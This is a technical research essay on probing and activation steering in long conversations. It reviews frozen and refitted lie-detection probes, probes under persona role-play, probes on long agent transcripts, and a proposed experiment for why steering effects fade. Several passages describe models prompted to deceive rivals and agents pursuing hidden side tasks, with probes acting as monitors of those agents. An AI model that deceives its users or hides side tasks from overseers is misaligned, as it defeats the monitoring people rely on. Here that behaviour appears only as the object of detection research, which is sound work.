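Fitting a new probe at each turn carries risks, even though activations change as a conversation grows. Jayabahu tested these risks on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 system prompts that told the model in different ways to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt, froze it, and used it to score the other 14 prompts. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on each prompt's ally trials.

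The refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 for the truth on rival trials, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The largest gap on the same trials of the same prompt was 0.080 for the refitted probe against 0.986 for the frozen one. Both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, so the standard validation would not have revealed the difference. In a steering study, a curve made from refitted probes could collapse at turn 12 even if little besides the probe had changed.

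Freezing a probe is also risky, because the direction that represents a concept can move. Jayabahu applied mixed-fitted probes from the game with a stated bit to the version with an inferred bit, and their scores fell as low as 0.282 in one model. Refitted probes reached 1.000 there, although on a different selection of trials.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a case where a frozen probe probably missed a real change. After their most intensive character training, a retrained probe gave lower truth scores to modern facts that the character's era would have rejected, but the frozen probe did not. The trained model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which suggests that the retrained probe was right. The training had changed the truth direction considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between the old and new directions.

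Steering doesn't change the weights, so it may rotate directions less than training does. But Lampinen and colleagues studied conversations in which a factuality direction reversed without any training, so we can't assume that a frozen probe that worked at turn 1 still works at turn 12.

### Lie detectors under role-play

Role-play makes aliasing worse because a persona changes the prompt, the expected answer and the likely wording at once. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception on 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered factual questions as the default assistant and as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. By the paper's definition, a good probe flags whatever contradicts the default assistant's belief, even when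 the persona would believe it.

In the first test, every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false answer followed a persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The second test removed this shortcut by placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The table gives AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
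|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in the model's turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes scored about equally well when the prompts differed. When the prompt was the same, the two trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell below chance, while the two whose training prompts did not reveal the label barely changed. In one exception, a probe built by another method from almost the same honest and dishonest instructions fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

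The compliance test checked whether a probe responds to obedience instead of truth. The model was given a sum, such as 7 + 6, and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance, and the exception had mostly ranked false answers above true ones when the prompts differed. Another test made false answers more likely than true ones, and a third gave the persona a false private belief.

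Von Klinski and colleagues think such confounders explain at least part of the failures under role-play. But compliance can't be the whole explanation. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score in the table and still scored 0.901 under the shared persona prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. By contrast, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under the shared prompt. So passing known confounder tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in a new context.

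The team trained the new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, plus questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. On those questions the true answer differs from the compliant one, much as in the rival trials in Jayabahu's mixed set. The probe's perfect scores on the confounders are unsurprising, because the team designed the training data to separate truth from them. The 0.976 under shared persona prompts is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

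These results bear on Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that a prompted persona changes a model's answers but barely changes its truth scores. The model may keep representing the facts while answering in persona, or the probe may be insensitive in that setting. The second possibility is serious because Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on plain statements outside any chat. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, a similar probe scored only 0.628 on the same Llama model's persona responses, whereas the version adapted to chats scored 0.899.

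Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether their probe transferred to the chat format. In Llama it scored 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance at layers 24 to 30, so their choice of layer was reasonable and an earlier one could have been useless. The scores were also somewhat related to behaviour, as models defended about 7 per cent of false claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above it. Together with the new probe's 0.976, these results make it fairly likely that a short role-play leaves the default belief decodable, but neither team tested long conversations.

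### Probes on long transcripts

The best evidence on length comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which collected 163,016 transcripts for detecting falsehoods. Of these, 1,764 are long, ranging from 5,493 to 190,011 tokens with a median of 54,354. In some of these long transcripts, the model reads an excerpt from a novel and then answers a question about it, truthfully or not. In others, it has to recall a detail after a long document or coding session. The team balanced the number of messages and the length of the replies between true and false examples, so neither predicts the label.

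They then tested the probes on transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks over many steps. Some agents also had a hidden side task. After each step, the team added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations at a supplied answer. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The largest Qwen3.5 model averaged about 31 steps per episode in SHADE-Arena and 67 in BashArena, so probes can work in contexts much longer than a short prompt.

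These scores pool early and late steps, so they can't show whether accuracy declines with length. The labels also favour a probe whose score rises over time, because every step after the side task begins counts as positive and every earlier step counts as negative. Honest episodes limit this problem because their late steps count as negative. The team also scored each step by the difference between a supplied "Yes" and a supplied "No", which cancels any shift the context causes in both.

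Hollinsworth and colleagues restored the earlier reasoning that the Nemotron-3 models normally drop from the context, which changed the amount of text but kept the steps and labels the same. In the smallest model, this lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60, which is close to chance. AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.08 in the middle model and changed by less than 0.02 in the largest. The added text was reasoning rather than neutral filler, so its content may have mattered more than its length. In a different test, where a hint pushed models to abandon their own answers, keeping the reasoning improved detection.

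Scores also depend on the type of probe. On BashArena transcripts from Kimi K3, probes that read a single token scored between 0.73 and 0.85, while probes that combined information from many tokens and layers scored 0.97 to 0.99. The gap was much smaller in some other models. Steering studies mostly use the simplest kind, a linear probe at one token, so the best scores may not carry over to them.

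### Whether the model uses what the probe decodes

A probe can decode information perfectly even when that information has little influence on the output. Jayabahu tested for this influence by steering along the probes' directions. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed probe decoded the truth perfectly, but adding its direction at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical length of the residual stream made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

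In a model that deceived because of a written instruction, the ally-fitted probe read the truth less accurately than the mixed probe, but steering along its direction changed the answers more. Across the strengths tested, the rate at which the model told a rival the truth when the bit was 1 ranged from 0.161 to 0.929 with the ally-fitted probe's direction and from 0.365 to 0.524 with the mixed probe's. However, every trial got the same push, so the larger effect may reflect a general bias towards answering "1".

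The best direction for reading formality from a model's activations may not be the best one for producing formal replies. Testing whether the model still uses a direction at turn 12 requires changing the activations along it and measuring the replies. Measuring the steering effect already does this for the steering vector. A probe can also show roughly where the effect is lost.

### Rules for a steering study

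An experimenter should fit a formality probe for the pirate conversation on unsteered text, at a layer after the edit. The examples should include equal numbers of formal and casual replies to users who want formality and to users who don't. If all the formal examples and none of the casual ones came from steered runs, the probe might detect only the steering vector.

The experimenter should then freeze the probe before looking at the steered conversations. Jayabahu recommends reporting refitted probes beside the frozen one, which helps here if each refit uses the same balanced design and number of examples. If the frozen probe fails at turn 12 but the refitted one succeeds, formality is still decodable, but along a different direction.

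The frozen probe also needs validating at the conversation length where it will be used. One way is to add a formal reply and a casual reply to each of several long unsteered transcripts and check that the probe still scores the formal one higher. Even if it does, all the scores can shift with length. Suppose formal replies score 3 and casual ones 1 after a short conversation, but 1 and −1 after a long one. The ranking is still perfect, but a steered model that stayed equally formal would appear to drop from 3 to 1. Subtracting the unsteered score in the same context removes this shift.

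A probe that passes these checks can narrow down where a loss occurred. The table assumes that the steering effect on the replies has shrunk. Each reading is the probe's value with steering minus its value without steering, measured at a layer after the edit.

| Difference along the steering vector | Difference in the formality probe | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Smaller | Between the edit and the probed layer, perhaps through cancellation |
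| Unchanged | Smaller | In the steps that turn the push into formality |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | After the probed layer, or in computation the probe doesn't track |

These patterns don't show whether the model was right to change. If a model still represents formality but stops using it in its replies after a legitimate request to talk like a pirate, it would match the last row even though it is doing what the user asked.

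## An experiment that separates the causes

Probes can help locate a lost steering effect inside the network. To find out why the formal model sounded less formal by turn 12, we need an experiment that varies the steering and the conversation separately and ends every conversation with the same question. Researchers have already tried two of the necessary controls, neutral filler and comparison with a reference model, on unsteered models, and both are harder to get right than they look.

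### Long conversations without steering

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, each either alone or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". When there were earlier turns, they came from one of four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the user does before the question |
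|---|---|
| Procedural | Asks the model to confirm rules for answering |
| Topical | Asks for short explanations of related subjects |
| Underspecified | Asks for the same things about invented terms |
| Misleading | Uses invented terms and nudges the model towards the wrong answer |

When asked the question alone, Qwen2.5-7B was right 72 per cent of the time, Phi-4-mini 61 per cent and DeepSeek-7B 14 per cent. As procedural turns accumulated, the odds of a right answer over a wrong one rose in all three models. With misleading turns, those odds rose slightly in Phi-4-mini, showed no clear change in DeepSeek-7B and fell in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also became less likely to say "I don't know" rather than give a wrong answer. The same number of turns could help or harm, so length alone doesn't explain the results.

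The procedural turns are full of advice, although they look like neutral filler. The user has the model confirm that it won't guess and will rely on widely accepted facts. Longer versions add new rules, including one against hedging that appears only in the 21-turn version, so the amount of advice grows with length. Neergaard and colleagues also matched the conversations by number of turns, but a reply that confirms a rule is probably much shorter than an explanation of biofuels.

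Filler for a formality test could go wrong in the same way if the user's messages were chatty or all about tax. The experimenter should match the filler's length in tokens as well as turns, then check that it leaves the unsteered model's tone unchanged. Filler can have very little effect on a model's answers. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measured how far a conversation raised the probability of a particular wrong answer. Neutral conversations changed that probability by −0.007 on average, compared with 0.303 when the user had insisted on that answer and then asked the model to ignore the pressure.

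### Divergence from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same history at each turn and compared their predictions for the next token:

D = Σ q(y) · log[q(y) / p(y)]

Here q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the test model and the reference model give to token y. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. In one task, the system prompt required three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while over eight turns the user asked for a more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline.

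The divergence fluctuated around a steady level. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised a judge's rating from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. This is fair evidence that drift need not grow without limit, at least over conversations this short.

Dongre and colleagues also argue that something pulls the models back towards an equilibrium. They fitted

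D(next turn) − D(this turn) = a + b · D(this turn)

and took a negative b as a sign of the pull. But a series of unrelated random readings also gives a b of about −1, because an unusually high reading usually precedes a lower one. Without reminders, the fitted values were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, and each fit seems to rest on only seven changes between turns. The estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B even rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The data fit random variation around a stable average about as well as they fit a restoring force.

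More fundamentally, the reference model may track the context wrongly. If GPT-4.1 misses a legitimate request and the test model follows it, the divergence rises even though the test model is right. If both miss the request, the divergence stays low. In the formal-tone task, the correct response depends on who set the tone. The system prompt required formality on every turn, so under OpenAI's ranking it is reasonable to count the user's requests for informality as pressure to drift. If the user had chosen the formal tone, the same requests would have replaced it, and the same curve would show context tracking.

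In a steering experiment, the better reference is the same model without steering. D then measures how much the vector changes the model's predictions, whether or not the change affects formality. If D and the steering effect on formality shrink together, the vector is probably losing influence. If D stays high while the effect on formality shrinks, the vector is still changing the predictions in some other way. D also falls when the next word is easy to predict with or without steering, so the experimenter should compare D at the same positions in the same text.

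### Four kinds of steering and four histories

The full design crosses four kinds of steering with four conversation histories, for a total of sixteen conditions. Suppose the user chose the formal tone and may therefore override it.

| Steering | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Provides the baseline for each history |
| Formality vector at every token | Provides the effect under test |
| Random vector of the same length | Shows what any push of that size does |
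| Written instruction to be formal, with no vector | Shows whether a loss is peculiar to activation steering |

The short history is a single exchange. The other histories each have 19 turns and about the same number of tokens as one another. They differ only in two of the user's messages and the replies that follow from them.

| History | Turn 8 | Turn 14 | Target behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
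| Short | – | – | Hold |
| Long, neutral | Neutral remark | Neutral remark | Hold |
| Long, with a request | "Talk like a pirate from now on" | Neutral remark | Yield |
| Long, request withdrawn | "Talk like a pirate from now on" | "No more pirate talk, go back to my usual tone setting" | Hold |

Every conversation ends with the same question, such as how to remove limescale from a kettle. The question has to make sense after any history and be answerable in either tone. An unsteered model writes the earlier replies, including the pirate ones, and the experimenter replays them in every steering condition.

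The neutral remarks should be as long as the messages they replace, because deleting a message also changes the length and layout, which may matter. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, tested whether individual instructions affected a model's code, both by deleting the instruction and by replacing it with neutral text of equal length. For the ten instructions compared, the two methods agreed no better than chance.

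Three subtractions then do most of the work, all in log-odds, with E for the steering effect and B for the baseline as before:

change with length = E(long, neutral) − E(short)

change with the request = E(request) − E(long, neutral)

worth of the request = B(request) − B(long, neutral)

Comparing the short and long neutral histories still doesn't isolate one cause, because the long one has more tokens, more turns and more replies in the model's ordinary tone. Pasting one long document into a single message would separate the effect of tokens from the effect of turns. Rewriting the old replies in a formal tone would show how much the model imitates them.

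### The random vector and the written instruction

A random vector is meant to detect effects unrelated to formality, but one is not enough. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, steered models towards occupations such as lawyer and professor. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for the target occupation raised the share of replies clearly in role from 9.3 to 32.0 per cent, while a random one added 2.4 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for analogies raised the score from about 3.2 to 3.9, while random vectors left it unchanged. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

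Testing ten random vectors would show how much their effects vary. But a random vector may disturb the model less than a steering vector of the same length, because most random directions probably have little to do with anything the model uses. A vector for an unrelated trait, such as optimism, would be a stricter control.

The written instruction sits at the start of the conversation and gets further away with every turn, whereas the vector acts on each new token. If formality fades under the instruction but not under the vector, distance could be the reason. Repeating the instruction in every user message, as in one version of the *DIAL* test, removes the distance but adds text that the other conditions lack.

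The comparison is still worth making because a decline under steering may not be specific to steering. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran 30-turn conversations and had a judge rate how well each reply fitted the role, from 0 to 3. With the steering vector, Qwen2.5-7B's average rating fell from 2.42 in the first five turns to 2.32 in the last five; with a role prompt, it fell from 2.37 to 2.19. They couldn't distinguish the two rates of decline, but with 18 conversations per condition, they could have missed a modest difference.

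### When the steering starts

Another comparison tests whether earlier steering matters. In one condition, the steering vector is on from the start of the long neutral history, and in the other it is turned on only at the final question. The text is identical in both, so any difference must come from the edited states in the cache.

If late steering works as well as it does after the short history, the vector can still work at that length, and any loss under continuous steering comes from the earlier edits. If both conditions lose the effect, the long text is the likelier cause. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues made a similar comparison in 30-turn conversations, keeping the cache from steered replies in one condition and recomputing the history in another. They found no distinguishable difference in the rate of decline between the conditions in either model, which fits Vitenko's finding that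 edited states had almost no effect on later words.

When the model writes its own history, the starting point also changes the text. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B in emotional conversations and had people rate the replies out of 5. The table shows the average of the four ratings.

| Steering | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Never | 3.08 |
| Later turns only | 3.16 |
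| First turn only | 3.37 |
| Throughout | 3.44 |

The order is suggestive, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and each condition had only 10 to 38 rated replies. An automatic measure from the same study shows why the unsteered condition is essential. About 78 per cent of replies were positive with steering throughout, compared with 33 per cent in a separate baseline condition. But about 78 per cent were also positive in the same multi-turn setting without any steering.

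Late steering has its own confound. By the final question, the context contains 19 replies in the model's ordinary tone, and imitating them counteracts the vector. A weak effect could therefore mean either that the vector works poorly in long contexts or that the model is copying the earlier replies.

### Who wrote the history

To measure that influence, the experimenter can script the user's messages and run the conversation once with the steered model and once with the unsteered model. Each model then answers the final question twice, once after each transcript.

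| Transcript written by | Steered model answers | Unsteered model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model | What a user of the steered model would see | Formality that the text carries alone |
| Unsteered model | Effect of the vector after ordinary text | Baseline |

Suppose the steered model stays formal to the end of its own conversation, and the unsteered model does too when it continues from that transcript. The earlier steered replies are then sustaining the tone, and the vector may have little effect by the last turn. A researcher who tested only on-policy conversations would mistake this for durable steering. With only replayed unsteered text, the researcher would miss the effect of the earlier replies and might report decay that users never see.

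Swapping transcripts shows that the text affects behaviour, but not which part of the text is responsible. The steered transcript may be longer or more repetitive as well as more formal. Some models are also less influenced by a replayed history that they would not have generated.

### What each cause predicts

The table describes each cause acting alone on the formality vector. "Effect" means the steering effect in log-odds.

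| Cause | Long, neutral | Long, with a request | Request withdrawn | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Effect shrinks | Effect is small | Effect stays small | Replies remain fluent |
| Text breakdown | Fluency falls | Fluency falls | Fluency stays low | Usually worse in on-policy conversations |
| Resistance | Effect shrinks late in each reply | Same pattern | Same pattern | Formal opening, ordinary ending |
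| Reversed effect | Little change | Effect falls below zero | Effect may turn positive again | Stronger steering makes it worse |
| Context tracking | Little change | Steered score and baseline fall together | Both recover | Effect stays roughly constant |

If the steered score and the baseline fall by about the same amount in the long neutral history, the model's ordinary tone has relaxed and the vector's effect hasn't decayed.

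The row for reversal assumes that the pirate role causes it. A direction can also reverse because of a conversation's subject, as it did after the chakras conversation in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment. This is another reason to use filler on many subjects.

The row for context tracking holds if the vector's effect adds to the effect of the request. If the request instead overrides the steering completely, the vector's effect drops to zero in the third history and returns in the fourth. Fading can also produce an effect near zero after a request, so distinguishing it from an override requires the neutral and withdrawn histories.

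Real results will mix these patterns. For example, a vector could lose a quarter of its effect with length while the model also follows the request. The design can measure both effects because they appear in different subtractions. However, the design can't separate fading from resistance that begins with the first word of a reply, because the output would look the same in both cases.

### Withdrawing the request

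The conversation is longer after the user withdraws the pirate request than when they made it. If length caused the drop in formality, the extra turns should lower it further. If the request caused the drop, formality should rise again once the request no longer applies. Recovery therefore favours context tracking, especially if the unsteered model recovers by the same amount.

With the numbers from the earlier worked example, the steered log-odds should go from 2 to −2 and back to 2, while the baseline goes from 0 to −4 and back to 0.

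Now suppose the steered log-odds rise back only to 0.5. The vector may have weakened, adding only 0.5 to a baseline that has returned to 0. Alternatively, the old request may still be lowering the baseline to −1.5, with the vector adding its full 2. The steered replies look the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires the unsteered run.

Unsteered models often recover only partly after a user withdraws pressure. For each multiple-choice question, Shnaidman chose a wrong answer in advance and had a simulated user insist on it with growing force, then withdraw the pressure. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer a probability of 8 per cent without pressure and 97 per cent under pressure. After the user asked it to disregard the pressure, the probability fell to 34 per cent, about 70 per cent of the way back to its original level.

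Explicitly retracting the claim restored normal behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and question set, while removing the turns that contained the pressure restored it in all 14. The experimenter can run a similar test by cutting the pirate turns and the withdrawal from the transcript. If full formality returns, that text caused the remaining loss of formality.

The pirate replies could be lowering formality as much as the pirate request. Shnaidman's histories contained both the user's pressure and the model's own concessions, so they can't separate the two influences. Zhu's results show that an old request can linger even without the model's replies in the context. The conversations contained only user messages, which asked for several extra functions in a piece of code and later cancelled one. Qwen3-8B still included the cancelled function in 1.1 per cent of programs when the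 user had asked for two extra functions, and in 40.3 per cent when the user had asked for eight.

Two stronger models never did this in about 600 attempts each. A strong model might therefore recover completely from the pirate request, which would make any loss of the steering effect easier to see. In a small model, the baseline will often recover only partly, so the steered result means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

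The wording of the withdrawal also matters. In one of Zhu's tests, a one-sentence note recording the cancellation lowered the share of programs with the cancelled function from 13.5 to 8.7 per cent, while the share was 14.0 per cent with an irrelevant note of similar length. In the pirate conversation, "stop talking like a pirate" would end the accent without clearly restoring the formal tone, so a model that then answered casually might have understood the user correctly. For this reason, the message at turn 14 mentions the user's setting, and raters should label the message before anyone runs the models.

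### How many replies it takes

The hardest condition to measure is the one in which the unsteered model talks like a pirate, because it hardly ever replies formally. If the experimenter collects n independent replies and a share p of them are formal, the standard error of the log-odds is

√(1 / (n·p(1−p)))

The squared standard error of the steering effect is the sum of the squared standard errors of the steered and unsteered conditions. After the request in the worked example, the true probabilities are 0.119 with steering and 0.018 without. The steering effect of 2 then has a standard error of about 0.81 with 100 replies per condition and 0.26 with 1,000. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so with 100 replies per condition the estimate could easily come out at 0.5 or 3.5.

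About six-sevenths of the squared error comes from the unsteered condition, so adding replies there reduces the error most. With only 100 replies in that condition, there is also a 16 per cent chance that none will be formal, in which case the log-odds can't be calculated.

Detecting a change in the effect takes more data. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a real change at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

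| Comparison | Fall in the effect | Replies needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long neutral histories | From 2 to 0.5 | About 80 |
| Long neutral history and request | From 2 to 0.5 | About 370 |
| Long neutral history and request | From 2 to 1 | About 720 |

The test for fading in a neutral history is by far the cheapest, so it makes sense to run it first.

These figures assume independent replies. A thousand replies from 40 transcripts provide less information, because the steering effect varies between transcripts. If the standard deviation between transcripts is 1, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 1/√40, or about 0.16, however many replies are sampled from each. Writing many transcripts and sampling a few replies from each is therefore better. The experimenter can calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole transcripts, as Zhu did with 67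 coding tasks.

Log-odds estimated from only a few replies per transcript are unreliable, and averaging probabilities across transcripts can make the effect appear to shrink when it hasn't. One solution is a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each transcript. Token probabilities are better when the answer format allows them. Shnaidman read the probability of each answer letter directly from the model, which gave an exact number for every transcript without sampling.

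For a formal tone, the experimenter could write a formal and a casual answer to the kettle question and add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in each. Subtracting the casual total from the formal total gives the log-odds of the formal answer over the casual one. This compares only those two texts, and a few unusual words could dominate the result, so it helps to use several pairs of answers and to check that judged replies show the same pattern.

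### Scoring the replies

Formality, fluency and appropriateness need separate scores. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance to the topic, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods. They averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. A score for the steered trait alone would not have shown either loss.

The judge of formality should see only the final replies, with those from all conditions mixed in random order. The pirate request would reveal the history and might change what the judge counts as formal. The judge of appropriateness needs to see the conversation but shouldn't know which steering produced the reply. This judge compares the reply with the "hold" or "yield" label that raters assigned before the experiment. Neither judge can be completely blind, because a pirate accent or a run of repeated words reveals some conditions.

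Garbled replies need their own category. Counting them as informal would make text breakdown look like fading. Leaving them out could also mislead, because the remaining fluent replies may be the ones the vector affected least. Replies that reach the length limit need a separate category too. In the last ten turns of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' Qwen conversations, the limit cut off 35.0 per cent of prompted replies and 8.9 per cent of steered ones, and all of these counted as failures. The steered model still led in late turns when they left those replies out, but the difference in cut-off rates could have decided a closer comparison.

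### How close published studies come

No published study appears to have run the full design. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues come closest on steering, testing all four kinds plus a combination of vector and prompt. However, their users never replaced or withdrew the role, and their main comparison over 30 turns was with a role prompt, not an unsteered model. Xenos and colleagues included an unsteered baseline over 20 turns, but the request stayed the same throughout.

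In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the desired style partway through 204 conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns. They scored how well the replies matched the new style minus how well they matched the old one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a steering vector scored 1.55, compared with 1.18 for a prompt. Because the steering was meant to produce the new style, the results show that a vector can help a model change style, but not whether a model steered towards the old style would change when the user asks for a different one.

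Shnaidman and Zhu tested withdrawal carefully, but without steering vectors. Nobody seems to have tried keeping a constant vector on while a user makes a request and then takes it back. A basic version needs only the four histories, each run with the formality vector and with no steering. With 1,000 replies in each of those eight conditions, it would take 8,000 short replies from one open model.
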